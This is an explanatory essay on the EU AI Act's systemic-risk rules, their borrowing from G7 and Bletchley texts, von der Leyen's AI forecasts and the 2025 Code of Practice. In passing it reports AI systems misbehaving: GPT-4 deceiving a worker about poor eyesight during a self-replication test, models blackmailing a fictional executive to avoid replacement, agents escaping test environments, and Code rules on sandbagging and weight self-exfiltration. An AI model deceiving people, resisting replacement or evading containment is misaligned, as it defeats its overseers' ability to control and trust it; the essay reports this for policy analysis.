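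In one test with tools, a tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemical database and a catalogue of compounds for sale, and asked it to find a substitute for a leukaemia drug. It found chemicals that the tester could buy. The supplier asked for a laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home.

OpenAI also let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI, test whether GPT-4 could survive and spread by itself. The researchers gave it a program that let it run code and hand tasks to copies of itself, then tested whether it could start with a cloud account and a little money, earn more, and set up further copies. It couldn't, although in one exercise it got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) by pretending to have poor eyesight. The researchers didn't have the final version of the model and couldn't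 train it for the task, so they may have underestimated what it could do.

Kutterer reviewed the same tests in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* and found that most of the risks had already appeared in smaller models. Only the danger from combining GPT-4 with other systems seemed new, and self-replication remained hypothetical. The legislators therefore listed at least one ability that, according to the best available evidence, models did not have.

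### A copied comma

The seven points in the G7 code appear in Recital 110 in the same order. Both texts omit the comma after "design" in the phrase "weapons development, design acquisition, or use". An older version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), includes it. The December draft of the Act also used the G7's phrase "devote attention" to the risks, which later editors changed to "pay attention".

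The copying was fairly open, since others are credited in the recital. The Commission had published the code on 30 October, five weeks before the compromise text, on its page *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). The definition of high-impact capabilities may have a similar origin. The Bletchley countries defined the frontier of AI by capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and by 28 November the EU draft used the same verbs.

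The White House version consisted of promises by AI companies to test their models. Where it mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then on the market. Several of its topics, including weapons, cyberattacks, tool use and self-replication, were also in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, though in different words. The G7 added nuclear weapons, interference with critical infrastructure, the training of other models and the chain reaction. The EU then applied a list originally meant for future models to a tier that also covered GPT-4.

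The drafters' omissions are some guide to their own views. They dropped the G7's reminder that cyber abilities can be useful for defence, and the Bletchley countries' references to "catastrophic" harm and to the "rapid and uncertain rate of change of AI". The Bletchley phrases come closest to stating an expectation about how far and how fast AI would go, and the drafters could have copied them as easily as the rest.

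The borrowing also made the list easy to agree on. France, Germany and Italy, which led the resistance to binding rules for foundation models in November, belong to the G7 and attended the Bletchley summit. Their ministers would have found it hard to object to wording that their own leaders had just endorsed. Spain's examples of systemic risk in October were mass disinformation and danger to life or health, so the more exotic risks seem to have come from the international texts.

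For these reasons the list is weak evidence of what the legislators themselves expected. They did consider self-replication and loss of control respectable enough to include in a law, which nobody in the Council had done a year earlier. They could have stopped after the recital's first sentence, which already covers accidents and harm to democracy. But a negotiator who thought self-replication was twenty years away, or would never happen, could have accepted the same text, particularly because it lists risks that others had identified.

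### Did the AI safety movement shape the text?

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions about where these worries came from. *EU policymakers* (24 November 2023), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, praised the EU for ignoring the "sirens" of effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Longtermism, a related view, gives great weight to the far future, and many longtermists worry that AI could wipe out humanity. The commentary said the EU had put fundamental rights first, while "almost-exclusive attention" to safety was spreading elsewhere.

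The commentary appeared twelve days before the December compromise text, and its author may not have seen the list. CEPS (2024) returned to the subject in January and noted with relief that the Act does not mention human extinction. The final text does not mention it either.

*AI Safety* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that in the 2021 proposal "safety" meant the safety of people, or of product components whose failure could injure them, but that by December 2023 the word referred to AI itself, so people's safety had arguably become a lower priority. The vocabulary did change, but the conclusion goes too far, because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by its effects on health, safety, rights and society. Even the strangest risks in the recital matter because of what they could do to people.

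Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* described the G7's wording as a tacit endorsement of the controversial view that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kutterer thought that "vigorous discussions about existential risks" had probably played a role in the drafting of the Act, alongside time pressure and the example of the Digital Services Act.

AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* accuses the industry of exploiting such fears. In its account, executives warned that civilisation could be lost while politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. If the aim was to distract legislators from those problems, it largely failed with Recital 110, which also lists discrimination and disinformation. But the companies' promises to the White House cover many of the same risks as the EU's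 list.

Khutsishvili (2025) argues in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* that the Act uses the vocabulary of AI safety without engaging with its basic concepts, such as alignment and control. The recital mentions both, in the phrase from Bletchley, but Khutsishvili has a point, since the Act never explains what an aligned model would be or how anyone could check.

The documents suggest that AI safety research reached the law indirectly. A safety non-profit tested GPT-4 for self-replication, the White House asked companies to test for it, the G7 repeated the request, and the EU copied the G7. By then several governments had backed the idea, but little of the original argument for it remained. The dispute has since moved to enforcement. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reports that many officials in the AI Office's safety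 unit have links to effective altruism.

### Two tests for the same tier

Lawyers raise a different objection, that the Act defines the category inconsistently. High-impact capabilities are enough to put a model in the stricter tier under Article 51, but under Article 3(65) a systemic risk must also have a significant impact and be able to spread. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) imagine one of the world's most advanced models with nearly perfect safeguards. Article 51 alone would put it in the tier, though it might pose no systemic risk under the definition. They argue for reading the articles together, so that advanced capabilities are necessary but not sufficient. The Commission's guidelines lean towards treating capabilities as sufficient, since a provider that contests its classification has to base its case on what the model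 can do.

Recital 111, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities". Yet under the same sentence, a model should count as presenting such risks if it has those capabilities *or* a significant impact on the market because of its reach. The second criterion looks like a leftover from the November draft's test of 10,000 business users, which the negotiators removed from the article but seem to have overlooked in the recital.

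Hacker and colleagues also find three ways to read the requirement that a risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Cyberattacks show the difference:

- If the whole category of risk must be new, cyberattacks don't count, because older models can help with them too.
- If the level of risk must be new, cyberattacks count when the most advanced models help an attacker much more than older ones do.
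- If the most advanced models only need to have the ability in question, almost any harm from generating text or images counts.

They would prefer the broadest reading but conclude that the middle one prevails. The middle reading fits the recital's statement that systemic risks increase with capabilities, and the Commission treats high-impact capabilities as unusual in its guidelines. Oddly, large-scale discrimination would then not be a systemic risk if an old model discriminates about as much as a new one, although Recital 110 lists discrimination. Such harms also fit poorly with the requirement of an impact on the EU market, unless "market" means something much wider than trade.

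On that reading, the recital's forward-looking items most clearly meet the definition, while it is doubtful whether the harms already familiar in 2023 do. Experts later drew up the Code of Practice, and its short list of specified risks consisted mainly of the forward-looking items.

Kutterer called the definitions tautological. High-impact capabilities are whatever the most advanced models can do, and systemic risks are the risks specific to those capabilities, so a reader still doesn't know which dangers the law means. Karathanasis, in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, adds that "high-impact" capabilities and "significant impact" on the market are easy to confuse, though the first phrase describes the source of a risk and the second its extent.

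To explain this muddle, Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the legislators, who added the concept late and hastily, used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for their uncertainty about what these models might do. In finance, the term has a narrower meaning, the breakdown of a whole system, as when one bank's failure brings down others. Only the chain reaction in Recital 110 clearly resembles that. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave a closer match, that many banks taking strategic advice from the same model could make the same mistake at once, but the EU did not use it.

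If Carey is right, the concept is evidence of what legislators expected. They would have had less need for such a flexible term if they had been confident that AI would soon reach human level, or that it would not. The term suits people who thought something serious might happen but did not know what.

### The list two years on

The future risks listed in the recital became more realistic fairly quickly, most clearly cyberattacks. GPT-4 had been poor at turning software flaws into working attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80–90% of the work.

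Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic scientific training make weapons. The Bletchley countries also counted narrow AI with dangerous abilities as frontier AI. The EU's tier leaves out such narrow models, and the protein model ESM3 seems to fall into what Qureshi and colleagues call a "blind spot".

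In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two leading models had succeeded in more than 60% of its tests of the skills needed for self-replication, though it doubted that an attempt would work under real conditions. On loss of control, Anthropic found in June 2025 that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail a fictional executive in a simulated company to avoid being replaced. The set-up was artificial, but this is the kind of behaviour that the Bletchley phrase describes.

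"Training other models" was the vaguest item on the list. In 2023 developers were already using text from one model to train another. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced a stronger example, though still an early and small one, of AI helping to build its successors. AlphaEvolve, a system built on the company's Gemini models, had found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the training time by 1%. The legislators covered AI's role in building better AI with only this one phrase. OpenAI had discussed it more fully in its 2023 report, calling it plausible that AI would speed up "the development of better AI systems".

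The choice of subjects therefore held up well, and most of the credit belongs to the people who compiled the list for the White House and the G7. It can't be scored as a forecast because none of its items had a date.

Familiar harms have continued. Hacker and colleagues give the example of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which produced sexualised images of people without their consent and at scale on the social network X. They describe this as a nearly perfect example of the risk from joining a model to a large platform. But simpler image models can make such pictures too, so it is doubtful that this harm counts as a systemic risk under the AI Act on the reading of "specific" that they think prevails. The Digital Services Act has no such restriction, and Hacker and colleagues consider it more future-proof than the AI Act.

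## What the Commission's president said about AI's future, 2023–2025

Ursula von der Leyen has led the Commission since December 2019, and officials working under her produced both the original proposal for the AI Act and the compromise text with the threshold of 10^25 operations. Her speeches are therefore an obvious place to look for any expectation of transformative AI behind the rules. In September 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, she quoted to Parliament a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, a risk the Act does not mention. In May 2025 she said when she expected AI to approach human reasoning.

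### The extinction warning

In her *2023 State of the Union Address*, on 13 September, von der Leyen said that AI would improve healthcare and raise productivity, but warned against underestimating "the very real threats". She then read out a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published that May. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people had signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Von der Leyen added that AI was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated", which left "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it.

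The policies she attached to this warning were fairly mild:

- She asked Parliament and the Council to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible.
- She proposed an international panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science. Technology companies would sit on it alongside scientists.
- She announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups so that they could train their models.
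- She wanted AI companies to commit voluntarily to the Act's principles before it came into force, and then to build towards minimum global standards.

Nothing in the speech would have limited what a company could build, and the offer of supercomputers would have helped more companies build models. Von der Leyen did not ask the negotiators to add anything to the Act. In its reply to a report by the EU's auditors, the European Commission (2024) recalled the speech in connection with investment in supercomputing, which suggests that officials saw the speech as an industrial policy announcement at least as much as a safety one.

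Von der Leyen spoke early enough that she could have had some influence on the law. Mangin noted in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative* that she spoke shortly before the trilogue of 2 October, and Spain proposed a stricter tier for the most capable models on 17 October. Mazzini's later complaint about "apocalyptic scenarios" covered her warning too. The warning probably added to the sense of urgency, but Spain named more ordinary harms, and the wording of the Act shows no sign of the speech.

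### A forecast in a budget speech

Von der Leyen made her remark about human reasoning in the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* on 20 May 2025. The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time, and the governments negotiated the current one in 2019 and 2020. She complained that 90% of the money was committed from the start and less than 4% was flexible. She said the budget had been designed for "a world which no longer exists", before the pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

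Von der Leyen used AI as her first example of why the next EU budget should be more flexible. During the last negotiations, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050 ..." She concluded that nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, then gave storms, floods and heatwaves as other examples of unpredictable events.

Her argument for flexibility would hold even if the new forecast were wrong, as long as the old one was wrong too. The expected date had moved by 24 years in about five years, which is a reason to be careful with the new forecast as well. She did not say who "we" were, in 2020 or in 2025, or what would count as human reasoning. In Paris three months earlier, she had attributed a similar forecast to "some" people, but by May it had become the Commission's own expectation.

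### What the Commission had relied on

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group in Dublin, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named Amodei, Altman, Bengio (a professor in Montreal) and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia.

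On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) counted 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America. A week later the letter had more than 200, as two of the critics, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), reported in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. The signatories came from computer science, cognitive science, psychology, ethics and sociology, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*.

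The signatories demanded that von der Leyen retract the statement, diligently evaluate AI companies' marketing claims, and seek impartial scientific evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. They called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and said the Commission had relied on "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" in the opening of the letter, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces. They thought repeating such statements would damage Europe's credibility and feed a speculative bubble. They also worried that it would make it harder for Commission staff to judge the claims of companies they were supposed to regulate.

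The letter named Amodei, Huang and Altman but not Bengio, who had no AI company to promote, and this omission made the Commission's evidence look weaker than it was. But Bengio's presence on a list doesn't show that he expected human reasoning from AI in 2026.

The ICCL then told the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, that at least one link in the Commission's reply had come from ChatGPT, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. L'Indipendente adds that the ICCL thought this might break the Commission's own guidelines on using AI. Such a link suggests that somebody found a source by asking the chatbot. It doesn't show when, but it raises the possibility that officials collected some of the evidence after the speech, to answer the request.

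A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested", though the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year. The spokesperson said plans therefore had to allow for several possible futures and could not be tied to old predictions.

This fairly summarizes why von der Leyen mentioned AI in a budget speech, but not what she said about it. She gave a date, and she said AI would "approach" human-level reasoning, not "reach" it. Coverage of the speech lost that distinction. MLex summarized her as claiming that AI would reach human-level reasoning, and the headline of Combs (2025), *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, used the word "superintelligence", which does not appear in the speech. The spokesperson was denying a stronger claim than she had made.

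### Was she right?

There was a reasonable case for the forecast in May 2025. It said only that AI would "approach" human reasoning. The heads of AI companies profit from high expectations, but that doesn't make their claims false, and they see models months before the public does. If there is a fair chance that AI will soon reason about as well as people do, it would be careless for a government to plan a budget running into the 2030s on the assumption that this will take until 2050.

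The objections to the president's statement were mainly about method. The Commission employs scientific advisers and could have commissioned an independent assessment, as the letter asked. Instead, the president presented the claims of a few people with a stake in the matter as a shared expectation, without defining terms so that anyone could check it. The signatories went further and argued that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning.

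Most of the results for 2026 are now in, and they support what von der Leyen said. In May an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Forecasting is closer to everyday judgement, since it involves weighing incomplete evidence. In spring 2025, when she gave the speech, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems by 20 points in a comparison run by the forecasting site Metaculus. By the summer of 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, a statistical tie.

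AI models still match human reasoning unevenly. In November 2026 Google researchers published Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they also had to answer repeated and slightly altered versions correctly. Most of their mistakes were in visual perception rather than in reasoning about text.

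The president's forecast that AI would "approach human reasoning" in 2026 was accurate, and in mathematics it was too cautious. The scientists were wrong to call it inaccurate, but this does not affect their complaint about the Commission's sources. A regulator that takes the word of the companies it supervises will sometimes be right, but it cannot tell when it is wrong.

### AGI as a reason to build

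Six weeks before the budget speech, the Commission had published a similar expectation in its *AI Continent Action Plan* (9 April 2025). The plan describes how models had moved in two years from processing text to reasoning and acting as agents. It says the next generation is expected to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", which it describes as able to handle highly complex and diverse tasks and to match human capabilities. It gives no date and doesn't say who expects this.

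The passage is in a section on "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. The Commission reasoned that Europe would need much more computing power to take part in the next wave. Europe's best supercomputers for AI had up to 25,000 advanced processors, and each gigafactory would have more than 100,000. The gigafactories would train models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, at least 250 times as many as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission hoped to raise €20 billion for up to five of them, as part of a €200 billion investment initiative that von der Leyen had announced in Paris.

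The plan mentions AGI again a little later, as a reason to help European AI companies grow with investment funds and public contracts. It presents the AI Act mostly as an asset, a single set of safety rules for a large market, and promises to make compliance easier for smaller firms. But a gigafactory could push a model past the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in about three days, so the Commission was proposing to help pay for the kind of model that it would then have to supervise as a possible systemic risk.

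Shrishak and Birhane see the plan as proof that speculation was steering policy. Shrishak is a fellow at the ICCL who signed the letter, and Birhane leads an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin. They object to the EU's aim of tripling data-centre capacity within five to seven years, noting that data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. They also criticise the Commission's "AI first" policy, which encourages organisations to consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions. Nvidia, whose chief executive was among the Commission's sources, makes most of the processors that gigafactories need.

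Their evidence that the forecast affected EU policy concerns spending and the promotion of AI. They don't claim that it led to stricter rules for AI companies.

### What this implies about the Act

The budget speech came 17 months after negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose models, so it can't have influenced them, but it could reveal a belief that von der Leyen already held in 2023. By her account, the Commission thought in 2020 that AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. If so, it presumably still thought this in April 2021, when it proposed an Act without any rules for general-purpose models.

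Von der Leyen didn't say when the expectation changed. It may have changed before the Commission wrote the compromise text in December 2023, which would fit her remark that September about the speed of AI. But in 2023 she gave no date and did not compare AI with human abilities. The MEPs' letter of April 2023 was just as vague about where "very powerful" AI was heading.

In 2025 she and her officials used the forecast to argue for a flexible budget and for computing centres, while promising to simplify compliance with the Act. Someone who thought human-level AI was a year away and dangerous might have been expected to ask for stronger supervision as well. This is only weak evidence about her motives in 2023, since the law was already in force by 2025 and she had no need to argue for it again. It does show that a forecast of imminent human-level AI can be used to argue for industrial policy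 as well as for safety law.

### The president in 2026

Von der Leyen's tone in 2026 varied with the audience and the month. In her speech at the annual conference of French employers on 27 August, she treated AI as one of six challenges for business and called it "an economic and technological battle". She summed up the strategy as "produce and deploy" and reported that the first call for gigafactories had drawn 77 proposals from 16 member states. She made no forecast about human-level AI and did not mention AI's risks.

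In her State of the Union address of 16 September, von der Leyen called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced models. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reported that she warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of models that improve themselves. She also mentioned recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code. She described the AI Act as "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place" and promised to work with Canada, the UK and others on evaluating models.

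Von der Leyen again relied on the companies, telling MEPs that their chief executives had said it was time to slow down on self-improving models and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too". Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, traced the phrase "pace the frontier" to an essay that Amodei had published four days earlier. Amodei had urged laboratories to slow down, let outside evaluators work inside them, and seek a US antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate. Altman and Elon Musk agreed, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. Von der Leyen promised to meet the major laboratories but gave no date.

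The charge of repeating marketing is weaker here because companies don't usually advertise by asking to be slowed down, although established firms could gain from an agreement that held back competitors. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute still disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Uuk welcomed the directness but told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels had no clear red lines and no answer for a system that nobody could show to be under human control.

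In the same speech von der Leyen said that Europe didn't have to develop the most advanced AI to benefit most from it. That is a retreat from the 2025 plan, whose goal was for Europe to train frontier models. At a summit in Dublin on 13 November she talked about using data from Europe's manufacturers, as B.T. reported in *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026).

On 30 November she and her special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented a plan for transforming the economy and society through AI. *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας* (Gaveas, 2026) reports that the plan describes the next 12 to 18 months as critical and proposes reforming taxes and the welfare state. Governments consider such changes when they expect AI to alter how people earn a living, and no comparable proposals accompanied the AI Act in 2021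 or 2023.

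## The 2025 Code of Practice

Article 55 requires the makers of the most capable models to test them and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify which tests to use or what level of risk is acceptable. In 2023 it would have been hard to write either into a law, because methods for testing and auditing models were still developing, as both Google and Parliament had acknowledged. The legislators therefore told the AI Office, in Article 56, to encourage codes of practice that would supply the details. A code can be much more specific than a statute, and the office can have it revised without another vote in Parliament.

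### Who wrote it

The AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Companies, universities and civil society groups could comment on each draft, but thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote them. The office chose these outside experts for their experience and independence, which included having no financial interest in the outcome.

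Several of the experts who drafted the code had taken part in the earlier debates. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. One of her vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, whose paper had suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, whose research centre had wanted the upper tier to depend on a model's impact on society, worked on transparency.

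The first two drafts came out on 14 November and 19 December 2024 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024), and a third followed in March 2025. By then the chairs had received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. Under the Act, the final version was due by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

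### Three chapters

The chapters on transparency and copyright set out the obligations of Article 53 in more detail. They apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, though the transparency chapter has an exemption for open models. That chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model's size, training data and energy use, among other details. Signatories must give companies that build on the model the information they need within 14 days of a request. Under the copyright chapter, signatories promise that their web crawlers will not get around paywalls and will obey machine-readable notices reserving an author's rights. They must also appoint someone to take complaints, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

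The third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The full text is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025). Signatories must always assess four risks:

- Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.
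- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

They must also look for other systemic risks, starting from a list of examples that runs from major accidents to the concentration of power.

Each company describes how it will handle these risks in a Safety and Security Framework. The framework divides each of the four risks into tiers based on what a model can do. For biological weapons, a company might put a model that can usefully help a novice in one tier and a model that can usefully help an expert in a higher one. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must be higher than any the model has reached, and the framework must describe the safeguards each tier would require.

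The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and for later improvements in the model. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary keep it off the market or withdraw it. The company sets the tiers and judges its model against them, but it must justify both to the AI Office. It sends the office its framework and a report on each model, and must normally update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

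Evaluation must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. Testers need access to a model version with as few safeguards as possible, since a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it knows. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could. The drafters considered 20 working days enough testing time for most risks and methods.

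In addition to running its own tests, a company has to bring in qualified outside evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. After release, it must give independent researchers free access to the model's most capable version, and it may not normally delay their findings by more than 30 working days. Spain had proposed compulsory outside testing in October 2023. The negotiators dropped the idea and Article 55 doesn't mention it, but the experts restored it in the Code.

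A company's security must at least withstand a team of about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. It must also guard against insiders, including AI models. Companies have to isolate their models, partly to prevent them from copying their own weights to another computer. GPT-4 had been unable to copy itself this way in tests two years earlier. A model is exempt from the security rules if anyone can already download a more capable one.

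If a model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm. It is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. If a model exfiltrates its own weights, that counts as a cybersecurity breach.

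### A duty to forecast

The framework must also contain "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" beyond the highest tier they have reached. Tiers are compulsory for the four named risks, so every signatory with a systemic-risk model must estimate, for example, when it will next build a model that is markedly more useful to hackers or harder to control. The estimate can be a range or a set of probabilities, and companies may pool their forecasts or use surveys. Signatories must explain the assumptions behind their estimates and how uncertain the estimates are.

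METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, included such estimates in a sample framework for an imaginary developer. Several other duties also require companies to look ahead. Every year, a company must check whether its framework will still be adequate for how it expects to develop and use models over the next 12 months. In each report on a model, the company must describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, and how later models may differ.

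These duties require companies to plan for progress, because a company can't satisfy them by describing only its current model. But the Code doesn't specify how fast progress will be. A company could forecast that it will reach the next tier in 2040, as long as it could defend that date. A company that can foresee a risk soon becoming unacceptable has to act before it goes any further with the model, which gives companies some reason to forecast later dates. The AI Office receives the full framework, but the public gets at most a summary, so outsiders may never see the dates.

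The estimates could be useful to the Commission, which in 2025 justified its president's forecast of human-like reasoning partly by citing statements from the heads of AI companies. Estimates under the Code also come from the companies, but officials can check the assumptions behind them.

The duty became somewhat narrower during the drafting. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required companies to estimate when they would develop a model that triggered any of their risk indicators. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) called for an estimated timeline, though not necessarily a concrete date, for every tier not yet reached, along with the milestones the company expected along the way. It also suggested the percentage of those tiers with an estimate as a performance indicator, with a target of 100%. The final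 version covers only the next tier and doesn't mention milestones.

### From six risks to four

The choice of which risks every company must assess was more controversial. In the table, "compulsory" means that a company must always treat the risk as systemic, and "to be considered" means that it must ask whether the risk is systemic for its own model.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
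|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory, including disinformation | Compulsory, more narrowly defined | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory, as a separate risk | Part of loss of human oversight | Not a separate risk | Part of loss of control |
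| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory, if illegal | Optional | To be considered |
| Privacy | Suggested | To be considered | Optional | To be considered |
| Child abuse material and intimate images | Open question | To be considered | Optional | To be considered |

Automated AI research was the most forward-looking item on the first list and went further than anything in the Act's recital. The drafters worried that companies would use models to develop better models, which "could greatly increase the pace of AI development" and make the results unpredictable. Many people who expect transformative AI soon base that expectation on a similar idea, that AI could speed up its own improvement.

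In the second draft, the chairs merged the risk from automated AI research into loss of human oversight. They didn't explain why in their note on the changes, but they mentioned that they had added the criteria they used for choosing risks. These included whether major international documents, such as the G7 code, recognised the risk and whether a model's developer could assess it. The final text still lists automated research as one way people might lose control, and companies have to tell the AI Office how they use a model to develop others. So the AI Office should get some warning if AI begins to do much of the research.

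Discrimination moved the other way, from compulsory in the first two drafts to optional in the third, where an appendix listed it among risks for "potential consideration". The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) objected within days in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), pointing out that the Act's own recital names bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. More than a dozen organisations and individual experts then wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. Their letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), addresses three arguments for making discrimination optional.

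The chairs had said they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The letter said that almost none of those frameworks dealt seriously with human rights or child abuse material, and that Google's and Meta's left out bias. This is a strong objection if the Code is meant to add something to what companies already do, but a weaker one if the aim was to get them to sign. The letter expressed a suspicion that the aim was to get them to sign, and a fear that the chairs were "under huge pressure" to reduce the Code to get more signatures.

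Another argument was that these harms arise mostly in finished products, so the firms that build those products should deal with them. The letter answered that developers influence such harms when they train and adapt a model, and that the Act requires them to assess systemic risks regardless of other firms' duties. Both sides had a point, since a developer can measure whether its model is biased toward some job applicants but can't know how a recruiter will use the scores.

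The remaining argument was that a systemic risk must come from high-impact capabilities, which excludes harms that older models also cause. The letter called this a misreading of the Act, but Hacker and colleagues later thought a similar reading would prevail.

Campaigners won back a requirement that companies consider discrimination, privacy, child abuse material and intimate images taken or faked without consent when they look for further risks. The final version did not restore the requirement to treat these harms as systemic risks, so companies can still conclude that none of them is systemic.

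### Measures that experts favoured

The chairs had little evidence on which safeguards reduce systemic risk, because companies had used most of them only briefly. Expert opinion was the next best source. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons and discrimination, who rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk. At least 91% of the experts thought each measure was technically feasible.

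| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work, depending on the risk | In the final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Compulsory incident reports to the AI Office |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Compulsory |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% | Compulsory outside testing, with exceptions |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | Listed as a sign of a healthy company culture |
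| Limits set by a third party that stop development | 51–78% | Companies set their own tiers |

The survey measured opinion and had other limits. The researchers asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and competent regulators supervised it. Only about 8% of the experts worked in industry, so the survey included few of the people who would have to apply the measures. Bommasani, a co-author, also helped draft the Code, but the study began before he joined the drafting.

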